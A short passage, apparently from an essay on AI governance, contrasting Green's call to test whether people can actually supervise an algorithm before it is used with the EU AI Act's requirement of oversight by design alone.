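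The disagreement is therefore largely about what to do when nobody has run the test. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has evidence that people can supervise it, which could delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. The AI Act allows a high-risk system on the market if its supplier has designed it for effective oversight, without explicitly requiring a trial of whether the people who will supervise it catch its errors. A harmful system could then operate for years under a supervisor who can't correct it.
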